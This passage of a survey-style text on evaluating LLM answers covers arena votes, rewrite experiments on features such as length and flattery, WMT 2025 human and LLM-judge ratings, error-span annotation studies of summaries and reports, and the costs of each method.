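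*From Weights to Words* (Wojtowicz, Nayak and Andreas, 2026) presents a method that infers what someone values from their past choices and describes it in words the person can edit. In experiments with 450 people on moral dilemmas and 449 on choosing films, the edits made predictions of further choices more accurate. Arena's voters never see what a rating model has inferred from their votes, so they can't correct it. An arena could adopt the idea, but nobody has shown that it works as well for long chat answers, which differ in many more ways than two films do.

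### Testing whether a difference moved the votes

*Preference Learning for AI Alignment* (2025) describes, in terms of causal inference, a problem shared by all methods that use votes. The data record which of two answers a user chose, but not which one that user would have chosen if one answer had been different. An experiment can supply this missing choice, whereas a better search for features cannot.

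*Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) tested how length, lists, jargon, flattery and vagueness affect judgements of answers. A language model rewrote an answer to increase one feature, then rewrote the result to remove that feature. The researchers compared the two rewrites instead of comparing either with the original, because any rewriting leaves traces that could affect the verdict. For each feature, they collected three human judgements on each of 100 pairs and took the majority verdict. Reward models and LLM judges assessed the same kind of pairs.

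LLM judges chose the flattering version about 75% to 85% of the time, and people about half the time. As with ratings, an even split can occur because some people like a feature and others dislike it. The reward models' preferences were closest to people's on lists. The models strongly favoured the version with a list and disagreed with the majority of people on only about 15% of pairs, so people must usually have preferred it too. This is better evidence for an effect of lists than any regression on arena votes. But the people were judging answers to someone else's question, and 100 pairs is a small sample.

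The rewrites are also imperfect. In the paper's example for length, the short answer says that exercise helps the heart, strengthens muscles and reduces stress. The long one adds that 30 minutes a day may be enough and mentions the hormone cortisol, so it has more facts and jargon as well as more words. *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (2025) treats LLM rewrites as approximations because nobody can produce a text in which exactly one property has changed. Someone has to read the pairs and discard those where too much else changed.

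An arena could run the same test on its own users. In battles between Llama 3 and GPT-4, it could show users a rewrite of Llama's answer that, at random, either keeps the jokes or removes them. If Llama won 55% of the battles with jokes and 50% without, the jokes would have raised its win rate by five percentage points. To have an 80% chance of detecting that difference, the platform would need about 1,600 battles for each version, which is a small number for Arena, though large for an academic study.

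Refusals are harder to test this way because removing one means writing the whole missing answer, which changes everything at once. A researcher could still vary parts of a refusal, such as whether it gives a reason or offers a safe alternative, and see which of them lose votes.

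## Trials of translation-style evaluation on open-ended answers

A question about how to spend a free afternoon in Lisbon has no source text to check answers against, so an annotator first has to decide what a good answer would contain. Since 2025, researchers have tried parts of the translation approach on chat answers, summaries and reports, with mixed results.

### Five recommendations from translation research

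Kreutzer and colleagues drew five recommendations from translation research and illustrated them with small experiments, mostly on multilingual models.

1. Use prompts that people wrote in the language under test. When the researchers translated prompts into another language and back, Aya Expanse 8B's average lead over Gemma 2 9B rose from 18 percentage points to between 20 and 32, depending on the translation program.
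2. Check whether chance could explain a difference, and whether the difference is large enough to matter. A few Hebrew prompts were enough to show that Aya did better than Qwen2.5 7B, but 300 Chinese prompts couldn't settle which was better.
3. Report results for each language and task as well as averages. On a European leaderboard, Mixtral 8x7B ranked second on average but fourth in languages with fewer than 10 million speakers.
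4. Read the outputs and look for patterns in the errors, and break the scores down by category.
5. Publish the exact prompts, code, answers and scores.

None of this requires a source text, so it should work for open-ended answers too. But only the fourth recommendation is about why answers differ. In the experiment behind it, the researchers sorted prompts into types and counted wins, without having anyone mark errors in the answers.

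Kreutzer and colleagues also call for richer human evaluation, such as marking errors. They concede that translation has better-defined criteria than open-ended tasks, and this limit matters most for this recommendation. They add that LLM evaluation is moving towards subjects with tighter criteria, such as coding and mathematics. That shift doesn't help much with evaluating open-ended answers such as travel advice.

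### Ratings by criterion at WMT

WMT introduced a Multilingual Instruction task in 2025, and four of the five people who wrote *Déjà Vu* co-wrote the report on the task. Kocmi, Artemova and colleagues (2025) explain in *Findings of the WMT25 Multilingual Instruction Shared Task* that no outside team entered a valid system, so the organisers tested 20 well-known models themselves. The models translated texts, solved linguistic puzzles, answered open-ended questions, summarised reviews and judged one another's work. On the puzzles, which had known solutions, the best model averaged only 36 points out of 100.

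For the open-ended part, the organisers wrote 100 questions with help from LLMs and adapted them into 20 language versions, which native speakers corrected. One question, for example, is a request for a news article about the opening of a shopping complex. People then rated 16 models' answers to 46 of the questions in ten languages. They scored each answer from 1 to 7 on instruction following, naturalness and coherence, using written descriptions of the scale. A 5 for naturalness, for instance, means the text has noticeable flaws that hardly hinder understanding.

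In the summary task, models received reviews of a product or restaurant in several languages and usually had to summarise them in yet another language. People rated 18 summaries from each of 17 models in each language for faithfulness to the reviews, coverage of the main points, naturalness and coherence. The report gives results for 12 languages. The table shows the average scores of six models.

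| Model | Answers: instructions | Answers: naturalness | Answers: coherence | Summaries: faithfulness | Summaries: coverage | Summaries: naturalness | Summaries: coherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 6.24 | 5.94 | 6.20 | 5.98 | 5.95 | 5.91 | 6.11 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 6.25 | 5.80 | 6.22 | 6.03 | 6.19 | 5.84 | 6.14 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 6.17 | 5.65 | 6.09 | 5.80 | 5.93 | 5.36 | 5.81 |
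| Llama 4 Maverick | 6.02 | 5.73 | 5.93 | 5.56 | 5.44 | 5.49 | 5.80 |
| Aya Expanse 32B | 5.89 | 5.33 | 5.88 | 5.61 | 5.53 | 5.59 | 5.81 |
| Mistral 7B | 4.49 | 3.88 | 4.43 | 3.66 | 3.92 | 2.83 | 3.50 |

On open-ended answers, all 16 models scored lower on naturalness than on any other criterion. Separate scores can reveal differences that an overall average hides. DeepSeek-V3 and Aya Expanse 32B had similar averages for summaries of reviews (5.72 and 5.63), but DeepSeek covered more of the main points and Aya wrote more naturally.

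A developer still can't tell from these scores which sentences to fix. Kocmi and colleagues report that summaries often lost points for naturalness because they used the wrong language or dialect, or left quotations untranslated. An annotator could easily have marked those passages. WMT's annotators marked error spans in that year's translations, but the organisers chose ratings for answers and summaries.

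The ratings also separated few models. On open-ended answers, the ten best averages were within 0.26 points of each other. On summaries, the ratings separated only Mistral 7B from the other 16 models in nine of the 12 languages, and separated none of the 17 in Italian. With only 18 summaries per model in each language, real differences would be hard to detect.

Kocmi and colleagues met several other problems:

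- They left out some open-ended questions because the answers were too long to rate.
- They excluded some models with obvious faults, such as Command R7B, which wrote Polish summaries when the prompt required Czech. The human scores therefore don't cover some of the worst failures.
- Raters of summaries only had to know English and the language of the summary, so they checked faithfulness against English translations by Gemini 2.5 Flash. A mistranslated review could make a faithful summary look wrong.

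### LLM judges with the same instructions

The organisers gave LLM judges the same instructions as the human raters, one criterion at a time. The table shows how often a judge ranked two models in the same order as the raters did, and how often it agreed with them on whether one output was better than, worse than or equal to another for the same prompt.

| Judge | Answers: pairs of models | Answers: pairs of outputs | Summaries: pairs of models | Summaries: pairs of outputs |
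|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 95% | 57% | 91% | 51% |
| Claude 4 | 95% | 56% | – | – |
| Command A | 93% | 57% | 91% | 50% |
| Qwen3 235B | 91% | 57% | 89% | 49% |
| Aya Expanse 8B | 58% | 48% | 76% | 38% |
| Mistral 7B | 55% | 45% | 71% | 37% |

The large LLM judges ranked models much as people did but agreed with people on only about half of the individual comparisons, the same pattern as with arena votes.

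Even the figures for individual outputs may overstate some judges' agreement with people. People often gave two outputs the same score, so a judge that gave every output a 7 would match people on all of those pairs. GPT-4.1 similarly gave perfect scores to almost all the summaries from between four and nine models, yet it had the highest agreement on summaries. Kocmi and colleagues suspect that the judges' rankings of models may reflect irrelevant properties of the text instead of the criteria. The judges' reasons might have helped to test this, but the prompt required them to return only a number.

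WMT says the 2026 task focused on methods for producing small multilingual models. In *Task-Preserving Multilingual Instruction Tuning for Open-Ended QA in WMT 2026 MIST*, participants Sant, Luque and Escolano (2026) describe the official score for open-ended answers as the share of rules that an answer satisfies, as decided by a majority vote of three LLM judges. Their adapted version of Qwen3-8B scored 91.4 in English and 47.8 in Finnish. A broken rule gives a developer a specific problem to fix, unlike a rating of 5 out of 7. But rules probably capture naturalness poorly, and naturalness was the models' main weakness in 2025.

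Sant and colleagues also used their own judge, which combined task completion, factuality, fluency and other criteria into one score from 1 to 5. The adaptation raised the score from 3.60 to 3.88 for open-ended answers in ten languages, but a single score can't show which of these qualities improved.

### Translations for a particular reader

Translation becomes more open-ended when the reader and the tone matter. In *Beyond "To whom it may concern"*, Merx, Vylomova and Cohn (2026) gave models an English sentence and an instruction about its purpose. One instruction was to translate "I am glad that you agree" into French as a casual, sarcastic message between friends. The model used the formal "vous" without this instruction, but with it wrote "Ah, super que tu sois d'accord, finalement", roughly "Oh, great that you agree, after all".

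This task lies between ordinary translation and chat, because the source fixes the meaning but the right tone depends on the instruction. One native speaker of each of five languages annotated 160 translations, marking errors and giving an ESA score for meaning. The annotators then gave each translation a separate score from 0 to 100 for how well it suited the instruction.

The two scores usually agreed, with a correlation of 0.86, but they differed by more than 20 points for 12% of translations and for 21% of those from conversations. One Khmer translation got 100 for meaning but only 50 for suitability, and the annotator explained in a comment that it was perfect but "the tone is too harsh". The ESA score alone would not have shown this fault. Other evaluators could easily copy this design because the Pearmut software by Zouhar and Kocmi already supports extra scores and a comment box.

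Gemini 3 Flash judged the translations too. The table shows the correlation between its scores and the native speakers'.

| Language | Meaning | Suitability |
|---|---|---|
| French | 0.87 | 0.82 |
| Indonesian | 0.87 | 0.75 |
| Ukrainian | 0.80 | 0.57 |
| Javanese | 0.74 | 0.66 |
| Khmer | 0.73 | 0.54 |

Agreement was lower on suitability in every language, which fits the concern that looser criteria make evaluation less reliable. But each language had only one annotator, so nobody knows whether a second native speaker would have agreed with the first more than Gemini did.

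When the translation model was given an instruction, the automatic metric xCOMET gave lower scores in all five languages, while Gemini, the judge, generally gave higher scores for both meaning and suitability. xCOMET's and Gemini's scores differed most for conversations and social media. Google made both Gemini and the main translation models, so they may share preferences, but Merx and colleagues found the same conflict with xCOMET when Qwen3.5 translated.

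### Error marks in summaries and reports

A few groups have had people mark errors in texts that aren't translations. Schmidtová, Dušek and Mahamood (2025), in *Real-World Summarization*, paid 124 crowdworkers to check short advertising lines that an LLM had written from hotel descriptions. The workers labelled each error incorrect, misleading or impossible to check against the description.

Agreement between two sets of human marks was very low. For hotels with long descriptions, F1 was about 0.20 when both the location and the type of error had to match, and 0.34 when only the location did. For hotels with short descriptions, the scores were 0.11 and 0.28.

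Careless work explains part of this. Only 24% of the workers passed both attention checks, one of which included the false claim that a hotel in Dubai had views across the Hudson River. When experts from the travel company re-examined 60 of the marks, they found no error in 32. LLMs weren't a dependable replacement. GPT-4o marked far more errors than people did, often for nonsensical reasons, while o3-mini's marks were accurate but few.

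*LLMs as Span Annotators* used crowdworkers who had passed a qualification test to mark errors in weather forecasts, phone descriptions and football reports that LLMs had written from data. The researchers checked 108 of the workers' marks and judged only 49 fully correct. Another 17 identified a real problem but put it in the wrong category. LLMs used as annotators were also correct in about half of the marks checked, though half of those marks came from a different task, finding propaganda techniques in news articles.

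*Cross-Domain, Multi-Task Data-to-Text Generation without In-Domain Training Data* (2026) reports that three annotators had a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.37 on which words were wrong. For errors labelled "misleading", agreement was close to zero or negative. The annotators agreed much more closely on how many errors each system made overall, so their marks were more useful for ranking the systems than for explaining a particular output.

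Professional translators don't do much better. On a set of web texts, Almaghout and colleagues found that average F1 between human annotators was at most 0.36 for any category of error. Low agreement therefore occurs in translation too, but the studies calculate agreement in different ways, so the figures don't show which kind of text is harder to annotate.

However, the people who checked weather reports and lines about hotels could compare them with data or a description. That makes these trials closer to translation than to open-ended chat, so they provide little evidence of how well people would agree on an answer with no source.

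### Which faults count

Open-ended answers have no standard list of errors like MQM's. *Measuring AI "Slop" in Text* (2025) built one by asking experts what makes AI writing bad. Five professional copy-editors then used it to mark passages in news articles and in answers to questions. They disagreed more about labels and terminology than about which passages to mark, and afterwards they met to revise the list. A usable list therefore seems possible, at least with a small group of professionals who can discuss it.

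One list is unlikely to suit every product, though. Schmidtová and colleagues told annotators to accept phrases such as "a local gem", which the hotel's description might not support, because the lines were meant to be positive. In a report for an investor, the same phrase could be an error. A company can choose a standard for its own chatbot, but a public ranking of all chatbots would have to apply one standard to all of them.

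Omissions are harder, because an annotator can't highlight text that isn't there. *LLMs as Span Annotators* says that marking spans doesn't suit omissions or overall style, and recommends combining it with other methods. WMT's coverage score addressed omissions in summaries, and raters could give it because they had the reviews. For the Lisbon question, someone would first have to decide whether an answer needs to mention food.

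Experts can make such decisions in advance. In *DEER* (2025), a benchmark of 50 research-report tasks, experts listed the content each report should include, as statements a judge could check. This resembles nugget scoring, except that experts, not GPT-4.1, choose the facts. The list shows what a report omits, but other experts might have listed different content.

Having several good answers to a question interferes less with marking errors than with comparing answers to a reference. An annotator can accept both the castle walk and the trip to Belém and still mark the wrong river as an error. As with translations, the marks don't help to choose between two answers without errors.

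Experts often disagree when asked to choose the better answer. In *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (2026), three experts compared each of 5,651 pairs of research reports. Any two of them chose the same report 71.4% of the time. Kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance, was 0.50 for law and regulation, 0.37 for daily life and 0.35 for the arts. Experts apparently agree more when facts can settle the question.

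### Who can check, and at what price

Experts can misjudge factual claims even in their own fields. *DeepFact* (2026) recruited researchers with PhD-level knowledge and had AI systems write reports on questions from those researchers' fields. Each expert picked the three reports they felt most confident about and checked 40 claims in each. The experts correctly judged only 60.8% of the hidden test claims with known answers. The claims were chosen because they were important and risky, so accuracy on ordinary claims might be higher. Even so, an error mark on a specialised report may itself need checking, and few other people may know the subject well enough to do it.

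Crowdworker annotation cost about $0.50 per text in *LLMs as Span Annotators*, while o3-mini cost less than half a cent. Schmidtová and colleagues spent almost £800 on 496 hotel lines, including pilot studies, and more than half of the marks they got were wrong. The copy-editors in the study of AI slop took 10 to 15 minutes for an article of about 870 words and earned $35 to $45 an hour, or roughly $6 to $11 per article for each editor. A company could afford that for a few hundred carefully chosen answers, but not for every answer its chatbot writes.

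The table compares the three methods. The costs come from studies of different texts, so only large gaps between them are meaningful.

| | Users' votes | LLM judges | Error annotation by people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost | No fee to voters, but the platform has to offer free access to models | About 2 cents per verdict | About $0.50 for a short text by crowdworkers, or $6 to $11 for an article by a copy-editor |
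| Reach | Any prompt that users send, with millions of votes | Any prompt, though agreement with people varies by language and subject | Usually hundreds or thousands of texts, in subjects and languages with qualified annotators |
| What differs between the outputs? | Not recorded; researchers have to search the answers afterwards | The judge can name differences, but may leave some out | Marked faults and their locations, but rarely merits or omissions |
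| Which difference moved the verdict? | Patterns across many votes suggest causes, which experiments can test | The stated reason may be unfaithful, but researchers can cheaply edit an answer and ask again | The marks fully explain a score calculated from them, but not another reader's preference |
| Is the difference a fault or a merit? | Not recorded | The judge gives an opinion, which is easier to check when the criteria are explicit | Annotators mark faults by a stated standard, but often disagree |
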